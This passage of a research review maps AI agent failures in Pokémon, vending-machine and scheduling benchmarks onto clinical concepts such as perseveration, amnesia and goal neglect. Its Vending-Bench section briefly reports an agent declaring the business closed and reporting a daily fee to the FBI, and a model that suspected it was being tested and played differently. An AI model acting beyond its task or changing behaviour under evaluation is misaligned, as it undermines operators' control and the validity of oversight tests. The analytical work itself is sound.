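More capable models have appeared since, and the task is evidently learnable. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with four billion parameters, on the human labels, and it located first mistakes better than the large models. Most steps in a run are correct, so to keep Scout from calling every step correct, they multiplied its accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on incorrect steps to get its reward. That strategy then scores zero, whereas averaging the two accuracies would have given it half marks. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate on one terminal benchmark rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. An error of a step or two still matters for a diagnosis,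 because the thought before a bad action may be the actual fault, so a person should read the steps around the one a model suggests.

### Engineering labels and clinical terms

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called HORIZON, which divides the same failures differently, into seven categories: environment, instruction, planning error, false assumption, catastrophic forgetting, memory limitation and history error accumulation. The researchers applied these categories to more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Two people who labelled the same 40 failed runs reached a kappa of 0.61. A language model reached 0.84 against one person, also on 40 runs, which shows that it labelled much as that person did, but not that it was more reliable than people.

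In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) merged over sixty error categories from 27 papers into six clusters: tool calls, planning, decline over long tasks, coordination between agents, security, and faults in the benchmarks themselves. They find it reassuring that several of the papers had independently arrived at similar groupings. This is some evidence that the clusters don't just reflect one team's taste, but they did the merging themselves and acknowledge that another team might group the errors differently.

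Several of these labels have a fairly close clinical counterpart.

| Engineering label | What the agent does | Nearest clinical term | Why the match may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated same action (Rahman and colleagues) | Reruns a failed action unchanged | Perseveration | The agent may not have seen that the action failed |
| Failed to adapt (Rahman and colleagues) | Recognises trouble but carries on as before | Poor set-shifting, the change to a new rule when the old one stops working | The agent may know of no alternative |
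| Catastrophic forgetting (Wang and colleagues) | Breaks a constraint that is still in its context window | Goal neglect, failing to act on a requirement one can still state | The label also covers constraints that have left the window |
| Memory limitation (Wang and colleagues) | Acts without information that no longer fits in the window | Amnesia | The harness, not the model, may have discarded the information |
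| Misjudged progress (Rahman and colleagues) | Thinks it has done more or less than it has | Poor monitoring | The environment may have reported a false success |
| False memory of step (Rahman and colleagues) | Recalls an event that never happened | Confabulation, a false account given without intent to deceive | A faulty summary may have introduced the event |

The catastrophic forgetting row combines two failures that are useful to distinguish. In Wang and colleagues' main examples, the agent disregards a constraint that is still in the context window, which is close to what neuropsychologists call goal neglect. Their fuller definition also covers cases where the constraint has dropped out of the window, which is a loss of memory. Anyone who wants to use their counts clinically would have to check the runs to see which failure occurred.

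Many labels have no clinical counterpart. A malformed command or an exhausted step limit is little evidence about control. Coordination between agents involves more than one "patient", and security failures often require an attacker. History error accumulation describes the course of a failure rather than a deficit. Benchmark faults correspond to a bad test rather than a problem in the person taking it, but they can be large. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a re-analysis in which one coding agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to 4% once the researchers allowed for leaked solutions and weak tests.

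A clinician would most want to split the planning label. Albayaydh and colleagues' planning cluster includes agents that lose sight of the whole task while pursuing one part and agents that lose track of which constraints they have already met. In a patient, the first might be a sign of goal neglect and the second a sign of poor working memory.

How often a label appears also depends heavily on how researchers set up the task and code the failures. Wang and colleagues attribute 94.9% of the robot failures to planning, but in that task the model received the objects' positions and wrote out the whole sequence of movements in advance, so it had little else to get wrong. History error accumulation accounts for 0.1% of their operating-system failures and none elsewhere, whereas cascades make up about half of Rahman and colleagues' mistakes. This is probably because Wang and colleagues name the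 nearest cause at the point where a run fails, while Rahman and colleagues also label every mistake after it.

### Evidence that the agent may not have seen

Errors of perception make up only 1.5% of the mistakes in Rahman and colleagues' data, but those agents worked in a terminal, which sends the model text that it can hardly fail to make out. The low rate is therefore no reason to dismiss such errors in Pokémon, where the model sees screenshots. Screenshots also complicate the definition of an error. Suppose the agent pushes a boulder past a switch that is in the picture but that the model can't make out. The push is a mistake if the coder counts the switch as evidence the agent had, but it may be a reasonable guess otherwise. The coder can't mark the first mistake in a game until somebody has found out what the agent could see.

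According to Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All*, Claude handled the text-based parts of Pokémon well in its early runs, including battles, but could not consistently interpret the game's few, coarse pixels. David Hershey, the Anthropic engineer who ran the project, said it was "not particularly good at understanding what's on the screen at all". This weakens Bradshaw's case for a lack of executive function. Poor sight would explain just as well why Claude did well in battles, which are largely text, and badly in caves, which it had to interpret from pixels.

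Two later cases are harder to diagnose. In each, the failure first looked like a lack of executive control and then like an inability to see, but the agent had actually reasoned badly about something it had at least sometimes seen.

Near the end of Pokémon Red, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches in a cave called Victory Road. Claude Opus 4.6 got there in about 30,000 steps and then stayed for months. It pushed boulders around with no obvious plan and solved one puzzle by trying every tile it could reach. Viewers later concluded that the agent couldn't see the switch. Trying every tile is a sensible way to find a switch you can't see, but an observer who hadn't considered the agent's vision could easily have called it poor planning.

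Other viewers then pointed out that the agent had mentioned the odd-looking tile several times. It had wondered whether the tile was a switch, but more often took it for decoration or for an item, and it tended to ignore items. An agent looking for somewhere to put a boulder should have tried the one floor tile that looked different. At one point, the agent wrote down what a switch looked like, and the note helped with later puzzles until the agent deleted it while tidying its files. So the stalled run involved some weakness of sight, a bad inference and a lost note.

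Opus 4.7 saw the switches and finished the game, but sight alone doesn't explain its success. The developer had also let the agent zoom in on the screen, store reference screenshots and enter longer sequences of button presses. The agent was also lucky that none of its creatures had learned Dig, a move that lets the player escape from a cave and so lose progress on its puzzles. Even with a switch's position in its notes and screenshots, Opus 4.7 took nearly a day on one puzzle to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

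**The card key in Silph Co.** The player needs a card key to get through Silph Co., an office building with many floors. The key lies on the ground and looks like a ball, as other items do. Claude Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps in the building, compared with about 29,000 in the entire game before it. It searched the same floors repeatedly for weeks, as if it could not switch to a new approach.

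The agent also seemed not to see the key. The harness put a small text label on characters and items, but the agent usually passed the key without comment or took it for an unimportant character. If the same label covered both characters and items, the interface may have contributed to that confusion. A commenter on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a blog post from December 2025, suggested that the agent had convinced itself that what it was looking for was not an item on the ground. If so, it ignored items because of that belief. By Rahman and colleagues' rules, the first mistake was then adopting the belief without evidence, and the weeks of searching were a cascade from it. The agent eventually picked up the key for no reason that viewers could identify.

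The same post describes an incident that separates sight from attention better than either long case. The agent was looking for an open path to a gym and walked straight past a tree it needed to cut down. Minutes later, after giving up the search, it noticed the tree on its way back. The tree was in plain view both times, so poor sight alone probably doesn't explain the miss. The post compares this to inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on a basketball game fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. The comparison describes the behavior well, but an agent's written reasoning doesn't list everything the model has registered, so the agent may have detected the tree without mentioning it.

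### Control tests

Every new model arrived with a new harness, so watching more of the livestream would not have settled either case. A better way is to save the game, the notes and the context window just before the suspected first mistake, change one thing, and restart the agent from that point many times, since the same model may act differently each time.

The easiest test is to show the model the same screenshot with no goal and ask what is on it, much as a clinician asks a patient to copy a clock. If the model can't pick out the odd tile in Victory Road, sight is a problem. If it describes the tile easily but overlooks it during play, the fault is in how it searches or how it uses what it sees.

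The investigator can then replace the picture with text that lists each tile and its position. A neutral description, such as "round plate, unlike the surrounding floor", works better than "switch". The word "switch" would help both an agent that can't see the tile and one that, like Opus 4.6, saw it and thought it was decoration, so the investigator could not tell from a success which problem the agent had. If the neutral text is enough, the agent probably had trouble seeing the tile. If only the word "switch" helps, it had trouble working out what the tile was for. If neither helps, the investigator can move on to memory and planning.

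Text takes up less of the context window than screenshots, so an agent given text may improve because it remembers more. The investigator can reduce this problem by keeping the same number of turns between compactions, or by making a milder change and adding labels to the screenshot instead of replacing it. In Silph Co., the labels would have to distinguish items from characters. If the agent reads "item" beside the card key and still walks past, poor sight is not the cause, and the investigator should look in its notes for a belief that rules items out.

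The aids that builders add are often too broad to serve as tests. Some Pokémon harnesses draw a map that fills in as the agent explores, and prompt the agent to explore everything first. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* credits this combination with working around many weaknesses in vision and spatial reasoning. But the combination also gives the agent a search strategy, so an agent that improves with it may have needed either the map or the strategy.

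Faults can also arise when the agent turns an intention into button presses. To test for these, the investigator can replace the presses with a command such as "push the boulder one tile left" and have the harness carry it out. If the simpler command gets the boulder onto the switch, the agent had the right plan but couldn't execute it through the original controls. The format of an action can also affect how many errors a model makes. Albayaydh and colleagues report that, in one category of a tool-use benchmark, models that used a dedicated format for tool calls averaged about 77.5 errors in the number of calls, compared with about 21 for models that wrote their calls as ordinary text.

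Wang and colleagues used a different safeguard, which also works outside games. For their web and operating-system tasks, they lengthened only short tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time. Since the model had already handled the same kind of page or shell, it is less likely to fail the longer version because it can't read or operate the interface. This could still happen, because a longer task can bring up a page that the short one did not.

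These tests are still worth running on newer models. Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed from screenshots, but it also drew on what it remembered of the game. In qingze's replication, it recognised one trainer by an opening line about shorts and tried to recall his team. An agent that remembers where a key is can find it while seeing much less of the room. Testing the model on a modified game, with the keys and switches moved, would show how much its progress depends on sight.

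## Separating memory failures from control failures

An agent that can see the screen and work the controls may still act as if it had never learned something it discovered an hour earlier. The model may no longer be able to read the fact anywhere, or the fact may still be available but unused. Reminding the agent of the fact should help if it resembles a patient with amnesia, but should often fail to help if it resembles a patient with frontal lobe damage, because such a patient usually had the fact all along.

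### Storage, manipulation and control

Clinicians distinguish several abilities that people tend to call memory. Short-term storage keeps a small amount of information in mind for some seconds. An examiner measures it by reading out digits for the patient to repeat, and most people manage about seven. Working memory also involves manipulating the information, so the examiner asks for the digits in reverse, and the usual span drops to about five. Long-term memory keeps facts and events after attention has moved elsewhere. Control is the ability to choose what to hold on to, when to search memory and which of several memories applies now.

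Brain damage can impair one of these abilities and spare another. In 1953, surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. He could still repeat digits about as well as other people but did not remember someone he had met minutes before. K.F., a patient whom Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described around 1970, could reliably repeat only one or two digits, yet his long-term learning was normal. Baddeley's patient RJ, who needed a hint to come up with "kangaroo", had a failure of control rather than memory.

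An agent's context window most resembles short-term storage, since its contents are temporary and immediately available. But it holds far more than seven items, and nothing in it fades. The notes file is more like a diary than long-term memory, because the model has to decide to write an entry and, in many harnesses, to open the file again later. The closest match to long-term memory is what the model learned in training, such as the order of the gym leaders in Pokémon.

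This arrangement has no separate component for working memory. The nearest equivalent is the computation the model performs on the text in its context window, including any reasoning it writes before it acts. Many chat interfaces delete that reasoning after each turn, so the model may lose a result that it worked out but didn't include in its reply.

### Long spans and weak control

In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of the standard tests to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They varied the prompts because models can be sensitive to small changes in wording.

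| Test | What the model has to do | Models' accuracy | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward digit span | Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | Usually manage about 7 digits |
| Backward digit span | Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | Usually manage about 5 digits |
| Operation span | Remember numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | About 53% |
| Reading span | Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98% | About 48% |
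| 2-back | Say whether a letter matches the one two turns earlier | 68–89% | About 91% |
| 3-back | The same, three turns earlier | 67–85% | About 75% |
| Flanker, conflicting letters | Respond to the middle letter and ignore its neighbours | 40–60% | 93–96% |

De Langis and colleagues found no upper limit on the models' forward span, but the models did worse than healthy adults at card sorting. The researchers conclude that these models have more working memory than people but lack the control to use it well.

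The forward span is a poor basis for that comparison. A person hears each digit only once, whereas the digits stay in the model's context window while it answers. A person reading from a written list could also repeat fifty digits. The backward span is more informative because accuracy falls even though the digits are just as visible, so the difficulty must lie in manipulating them.

The flanker result is also ambiguous. In the conflicting condition, the middle letter is assigned one response and its neighbours are assigned the other. A model will fail if it can't ignore the neighbours, but also if it has trouble working out which letter is in the middle. Either kind of model would do well when all the letters are assigned the same response, as the tested models did. Using neighbours with no assigned response would help to separate the two explanations. No model in the study showed the reverse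 pattern of poor storage and good control, so the control tests may also simply have been harder than the storage tests.

Reasoning helped on some tasks but not others. On conflicting letters, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason scored 91%, up from 47%, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 64% to 98.5%. Reasoning also helped some weaker models reverse digits, though not reliably, and it did not improve reading span. Some models repeated nearly identical steps without reaching an answer, and others used hundreds or thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on a choice that takes a person half a second.

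The six main models date from 2024, and the reasoning versions from 2025. They are much smaller than the models that finished Portal or Minecraft in 2026, so their scores can't be used to diagnose those agents. The tests are still useful, especially the comparison between repeating a list and reversing it.

### Old values that get in the way

A fact can be in an agent's context window and still be hard to use because older versions of it are there too. Psychologists call this proactive interference, when something a person learned earlier disrupts their recall of something they learned later. People with a larger working memory tend to resist it better.

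*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested models with a stream of updates, such as a patient's blood pressure recorded as 120, then 128, then 125, and asked for only the last value. In the main experiment, the stream covered 46 quantities, each updated between 3 and 400 times, in mixed order. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. At first, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one. With more updates, they came from further back, and eventually many models gave values that had never appeared in the stream.

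More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the length fixed and changed only the number of quantities the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right with two quantities and under 5% right with 46. This rules out length as the whole explanation. It does not isolate interference quite as well as they suggest, because the number of outdated values in the text also stayed the same while the number of quantities to track grew.

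Across 30 open models, model size predicted resistance to interference, but context window length did not. Telling a model to forget the earlier values barely helped, although people benefit from such instructions. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the regression excluded reasoning models because they took too long to answer.

A Pokémon agent's context window can contain twenty past positions and one current position. If the agent acts on an old one, an investigator who searches the window will find the correct position and may conclude that memory is fine and control is at fault. Psychologists would disagree among themselves about that label, because many treat resistance to interference as part of both working memory and control. The practical test is to delete the outdated positions, leave the current one where it is and restart the agent. If it then goes the right way, the old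 positions were the problem.

### A secret word

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the other player guesses its letters. A model can appear to host the game well, but if the interface deletes its reasoning between turns, there may be no secret word. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that no improvement to the model could fix this.

Suppose the board shows "_a_e" and the next guess is K. The host must say yes if the word is "cake" and no if it is "gate". The host model draws its reply y from a probability distribution, π(y | H, x), that depends only on the public conversation H and the new guess x. H and x are the same for either word, so the probability of a yes is also the same and can't be right for both. The host can stay consistent only by revealing the word or storing it privately.

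To test this, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model for its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the board. A consistent host says yes only to the word it revealed. Four open models were consistent in 2–12% of games. With one of four existing memory systems added, they were consistent in 0–14%, because those systems store what the players said, and nobody had said the word. When the software made the model rewrite a short private note on every turn, consistency rose to 76–100%.

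The same experiment also includes a good test of control. In another version, the model had a private note but decided for itself when to update it, and consistency was only 12–78%. Qwen3 32B fell from 92% to 12%. Both versions gave the model somewhere to keep the word, so most of that drop must come from how it used the note, though having to choose among tools may also have caused errors.

A private note did not always help. When Qwen3 32B played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose, it was consistent in only 18% of games, even with forced updates to the note. The model tended to reveal the illness, which better storage doesn't prevent.

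### Counting, adding and recognising duplicates

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured several abilities within the same run. A small model, Qwen3 8B with reasoning switched off, received 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it also had to mark the record as a duplicate. Each step is easy by itself, and the model's own answers stayed in its context window.

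Only one of the three abilities clearly worsened during a run. The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps, and its errors in copying and adding stayed fairly steady. But the chance of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. The model still recognised codes from 5 or 40 steps back as well as before, but it missed codes from much further back. It also began to call new codes duplicates, with one such false alarm before step 200 and 39 after it. These errors look like interference from the growing number of earlier codes, although the text was also getting longer, which could have contributed.

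Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before every record. The model now miscounted in all 20 runs, but its copying and adding were affected far less, if at all. In another experiment, Serval secretly raised one of the model's past counts by ten. The model continued from the false number in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

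The test closest to a memory treatment kept the irrelevant text but added the exact count before each message. Over 200 steps, the model miscounted in 15 of 20 runs without the count and in none with it. With neutral text of the same length instead of the count, it miscounted in 19 runs, so the extra words alone did not produce the benefit. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, only four recovered and stayed correct to the end, and five never recovered.

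Restoring one piece of information can also impair another ability. A list of the codes seen so far cut duplicate errors to about a quarter, but it made the model miscount in every run. An investigator who looked only at the overall success rate might conclude that the list was useless and that poor memory for codes had never been a problem. This is a good reason to score each ability separately when restoring information, although the results come from one small model on an artificial task, and a model that reasons may behave differently.

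### The vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a longer and more natural task. Each agent received $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, have a second agent stock the machine, and set prices. The agent could read the last 30,000 tokens of its history and had a scratchpad and two databases for anything older.

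Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that derailed, often starting when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email. The goods came later that day, so its attempt to stock the machine failed. A person would probably have waited or checked again. One Sonnet agent declared the business closed, then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

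Memory loss is a poor explanation for these cases, because the agent could get the missing fact by checking its storage again. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent gave up after about 245 messages. Some 800 messages later, it reread an email that had been in its inbox for much of that time, noticed that the email was dated after the failed attempt to restock, and went back to selling.

Backlund and Petersson also tested whether agents failed when their context window filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the 30,000-token window filled. The correlation was only 0.167, and they conclude in the abstract that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits.

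The data can't support that conclusion. We can infer little about individual runs from nine averages, and one model largely determines the result. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its context window on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. That higher figure would not prove the opposite either, because an agent that sends many messages a day takes fewer days both to fill its window and to reach the 2,000-message limit.

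A more basic problem with the comparison is that an agent relying on its window starts to lose facts only once the window is full, when each new message pushes out an old one. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its window filled. This is evidence against trouble handling a growing text, but it is also what one would expect if the agent later needed something it had lost. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows had filled. The other two, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro, stopped on average while their whole history was still in the window, which is better evidence against forgetting.

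Two other results suggest that limited storage did not cause the failures. GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of history than with 10,000, which would be strange if it was failing for lack of information. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one back, so the summaries could not have served as memory, though writing them may have helped it think.

Newer agents rarely fail this way. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second at $14,428, while Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5. The best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and show no decline. Vending-Bench 2 has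 better tools for notes and reminders than the original, which may explain part of the improvement.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, well above those scores. But a low score no longer suggests that the agent lost track of what it was doing. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November. The model remembered the benchmark's original paper from training and suspected that it was being tested. When a supplier went out of business, it took this for a set-up, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices.

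### How far the comparison with amnesia goes

A viewer who had watched Claude play Pokémon for much of 2025 compared Opus 4.5 to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories and relies on written notes. Like such a person, the model keeps its general knowledge but learns nothing permanent during the run, so it depends on what it has written down. Opus 4.5 could repeat a route it had worked out earlier if it had a good note, but it could lose days if a note was false.

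A diagnosis of memory failure alone fits the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet less well than Opus 4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took notes diligently but seldom seemed to read them, and it rarely used anything more than a few messages old, even when the text was still in its context window. A patient who keeps a diary but never opens it has a problem with control as well as memory. Opus 4.5 was much better at both reading its notes and using recent events, and much of the time it appeared to remember the last fifteen minutes. Its vision had also improved, which probably made its notes more accurate.

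Memory and control failures can combine, as they did when Opus 4.6 deleted a note on floor switches in Victory Road. Without the note, the agent was like an amnesic patient who has lost a page of their diary. This was a memory failure caused by a control failure, because the agent had deleted the note after misjudging which information it would need. Restoring the note would help the agent with the next puzzle but would not stop it from deleting the note again.

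The comparison with amnesia does not hold for recent events. A patient with severe amnesia can lose the start of a conversation once something else takes their attention, whereas an agent can reread the conversation word for word until the next compaction. If an agent's failures come from this kind of amnesia, they should be more common just after compaction and should involve facts missing from both the summary and the notes. If an agent ignores a sentence that is still in its context window, the failure has some other cause.

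Patients with amnesia can also improve at a skill without remembering the practice, as Molaison did when he traced a star in a mirror over several days. Most agents can't, because their weights are fixed. If such an agent performs better on the third day, the improvement has to come from text it can read, a change in the harness or luck.

### Restore the fact and see whether the behaviour recovers

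To separate a memory failure from a control failure, the investigator identifies the fact that would have prevented the agent's first mistake. Starting from a saved copy of the run just before that mistake, the investigator checks where the fact was at that moment, then gives it back to the agent and sees whether the agent now behaves sensibly. If the agent recovers, the interpretation depends on where the fact was.

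| Where the fact was | What to change | What recovery suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere the agent could read it | State it before each choice | The agent had lost it, or the harness had removed it |
| In a notes file the agent had not opened | Prompt the agent to check its notes, without stating the fact | Storage was fine, but the agent did not look |
| In the window, among older versions | Delete the older versions | Interference |
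| In the window, with no rival versions | State it again before each choice | The agent had trouble finding or using it |

The statement should give the fact without advice. For example, it could say "The switch is the round plate by the east wall" but not "push the boulder east", because an agent that recovers after reading a plan may have needed either the fact or the plan. Other restarts should receive neutral text of the same length, as in Serval's experiment. The fact should appear at every step, since a single reminder may fail even when the diagnosis is right. If the missing item is an instruction, recovery is harder to interpret because a reminder also prompts the agent to act.

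If the agent has the correct information in its context at every step and shows that it can read it, but still repeats the same failed action, the investigator can stop looking for a memory failure and ask why the agent does not try something else.

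## Diagnosing loops: perseveration and failure to switch

Perseveration, or continuing a response or rule after it has stopped being appropriate, is a well-known sign of frontal lobe damage, but healthy people do it too. In *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, Brugger and Gardner had students add 1,000, 40, 1,000, 30, 1,000, 20, 1,000 and 10, in that order. The total is 4,100, but 70% of the students answered 5,000. They seem to have carried a pattern from the earlier sums one step too far. Since almost anyone can make such a mistake, an examiner learns more from whether a person keeps making it after hearing that it is wrong.

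### Three kinds of repetition

Clinicians often divide perseveration into three kinds, a scheme Sandson and Albert introduced in 1984. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* summarises continuous perseveration as continuing a behaviour for too long, recurrent perseveration as unintentionally giving an earlier response to something new, and stuck-in-set perseveration as keeping to a category or way of thinking for too long. Agents can behave in ways that resemble each kind.

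| Kind | In a patient | In an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Draws a dozen loops when the examiner wanted three | Writes the same phrase until it runs out of space |
| Recurrent | Names a pen correctly, then calls a key a pen | Means to open a new file but enters the name of the last one |
| Stuck-in-set | Still sorts cards by colour after the rule has changed to shape | Looks for an entrance in the same wall for days |

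The agent in the first row is stuck in token repetition, where a model keeps repeating the same words within a single output. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) looks for the cause in features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that respond to particular content. The model gets no feedback from its environment between repeated words, so it has no failure to learn from. An agent that repeats a strategy does get a result after each attempt, but tries the same strategy again anyway. Penalising repeated words can often stop token repetition, but it would do little for an agent that explains the same bad plan in different words each time.

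Counting identical actions is a poor way to find repeated strategies. An agent walking down a long corridor in Pokémon should press the same button forty times, and an agent looking for a door that doesn't exist may never enter the same sequence twice. In animal experiments, an animal on a low dose of amphetamine keeps choosing the same object even when reaching it takes a different movement, so it must be repeating a choice and not just a movement. An investigator could test for a repeated strategy in a similar way, by moving the agent to another side of the building and seeing whether it walks back to the same wall.

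### How examiners score perseveration

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the sorting rule changes without warning. *Shared cognitive mechanisms of hypnotizability with executive functioning and information salience* notes that patients with prefrontal damage often learn the first rule but struggle to drop it despite feedback that it no longer applies.

Suppose the rule has just changed from colour to shape. The patient sorts the next card by colour and is told that this is wrong. The patient had no way to know the rule had changed, so the simple scoring in *The Negative Impact of Noise on Adolescents’ Executive Function* does not count this error as perseverative. If the patient sorts by colour again, the second error is perseverative. The scheme separately scores failure to maintain set, which is an error after at least five correct sorts in a row under the same rule. A patient who makes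 many of these errors can find a rule but has trouble continuing to follow it.

The full clinical scoring is harder. According to *An improved diagrammatic procedure*, the patient's responses determine which rule counts as perseverated, so it isn't always the previous rule. A patient who makes a run of clear errors by sorting by number can start to perseverate on number, even if number was never the correct rule. This is useful for diagnosing agents, which often repeat strategies that never worked. When a card matches on two features, the examiner can't tell which one the patient used. The response then counts as perseverative only if it fits the perseverated rule and falls between two unmistakable perseverative errors.

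### Card sorting by language models

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave a 64-card version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with ten runs in each of four conditions. They also tested 30 healthy adults. The sorting rule changed after ten correct sorts in a row. When the models read descriptions of the cards and reasoned step by step, they completed between 4.6 and 5.0 rules on average, compared with 4.7 for people. When they had to answer immediately, no model averaged more than 0.5.

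The title's claim of human-level flexibility therefore holds only for models that reason before answering, and mostly for text. With pictures, Claude still completed 4.8 rules, but Gemini completed 2.9 and GPT-4o 2.5. At least part of that gap comes from misreading the images, since GPT-4o almost always counted six cards in a picture of five.

Claude in its best condition made 6.3 perseverative errors and people made 6.9, despite their good scores, but about five errors in each case were unavoidable. Hao and colleagues count every sort that follows the previous rule, including the first one after a change, and anyone who completes five rules meets five changes. A low count can also be misleading. Gemini made only 1.7 perseverative errors when it had to answer immediately from pictures, because it rarely found a rule and so had few chances to persist with an old one.

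Newer models do well on harder versions of the task. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 11 people. The best models reached or exceeded the human range on text. The weaker ones had trouble with pictures, and most of their errors came after they had found the right rule, when they drifted away from it or returned to one they had already ruled out. The smaller models that De Langis and colleagues tested did worse than healthy adults even on text, so the result depends heavily on the model.

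### When a tool stops working

A card test has little in common with an agent's ordinary work. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) describes a closer equivalent built from software tools. On each of 90 turns, a simulated user asks the agent to arrange a meeting, such as 75 minutes on Tuesday morning for Hiroshi and Lena. The agent can look for a free slot with any of fifteen tools in three groups, A, B and C. The tools all take the same inputs, and their names and descriptions don't indicate which ones work. Only one group works at any time, and tools from the other two return only a failure message.

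Group A works for the first 15 turns, and then B takes over. After turn 40, Ye saves the session and continues it in three versions. In one, A works again; in another, B continues to work; and in the third, C works for the first time. Each version splits in the same way after turn 65, which gives nine paths. The versions without a change are controls. They show what the agent would have done from the same starting point if the working group had not changed. Ye ran 16 of these trees for each of four models. No run was long enough to trigger compaction, so the agent could always read the full history of which tools had worked and which had failed.

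The main measure, Φ (phi), is a product. For each stretch of turns after a scheduled change point, Ye takes the share *s* of slot-finding calls that went to the working group, then multiplies the shares:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

If an agent sends 20 of 25 calls to the working group in the first stretch, 15 of 30 in the second and 6 of 24 in the third, its shares are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, and Φ is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.1. A complete failure to switch in one stretch makes Φ zero, however well the agent does in the others. Φ also penalizes caution. An agent that calls one working tool and one failing tool on every turn can arrange every meeting, but it scores only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

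Ye therefore also reports the task completion rate and the single-routine rate, which is the proportion of stretches in which the agent called the same combination of groups on every turn. A fixed routine can still be a good one, since an agent that always called all three groups would have a single-routine rate of 100% and never miss the working group.

| Model | Single-routine rate | Turns completed after the change from B to C | Φ, usual prompt | Φ, adaptive prompt | Main reason for low Φ |
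|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 66% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 | Never settles on one group |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 | Goes back to an old group |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 | Goes back to an old group |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 | Calls other groups as well |

The last column rests mainly on an analysis in Ye's appendix, the most useful part of the study for diagnosis. An agent can only perseverate on group B if it has first settled on B. Ye counted a run as settled if at least 80% of the calls in turns 36 to 40 went to B. DeepSeek settled in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When C then took over and these two models missed it, they went back almost entirely to B, which is the classic perseverative error. MiMo settled in only two runs. It often kept to a fixed mixture of A and B instead and missed many meetings once C took over, so it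 had trouble settling on the group that worked rather than trouble leaving it later. GPT-5.5 also settled in only two runs, but because it kept calling other groups alongside the one that worked. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in six runs, hedged in the same way and completed 99% of turns after the change to C.

GPT-5.5 and MiMo thus have nearly the same Φ, but only MiMo has a serious problem.

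### What the agents made of the failures

The transcripts suggest why some agents did not switch. In one run, DeepSeek had used group A from the start and ignored both changes. At turn 41 it tried two tools from A, noted "All failed", and drafted the email using an afternoon time that a time-zone tool had returned. DeepSeek had registered the failure, but the failure hardly hindered it because another tool had supplied a plausible answer. In another run, MiMo took the failure messages to mean that nobody was free on Tuesday morning. It tried more tools from A and B but none from C, and wrote an email about the lack of availability.

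Ye tested whether clearer messages would help by telling the agent that the failed tool was temporarily unavailable. The clearer messages made almost no difference to Φ for GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, but Ye ran only four or five of these trials per model and did not include MiMo, the model that had misread the message in the transcript. The harness may also have discouraged switching to unfamiliar tools, because every agent's standard prompt included the instruction to "be targeted and efficient in your exploration and investigations".

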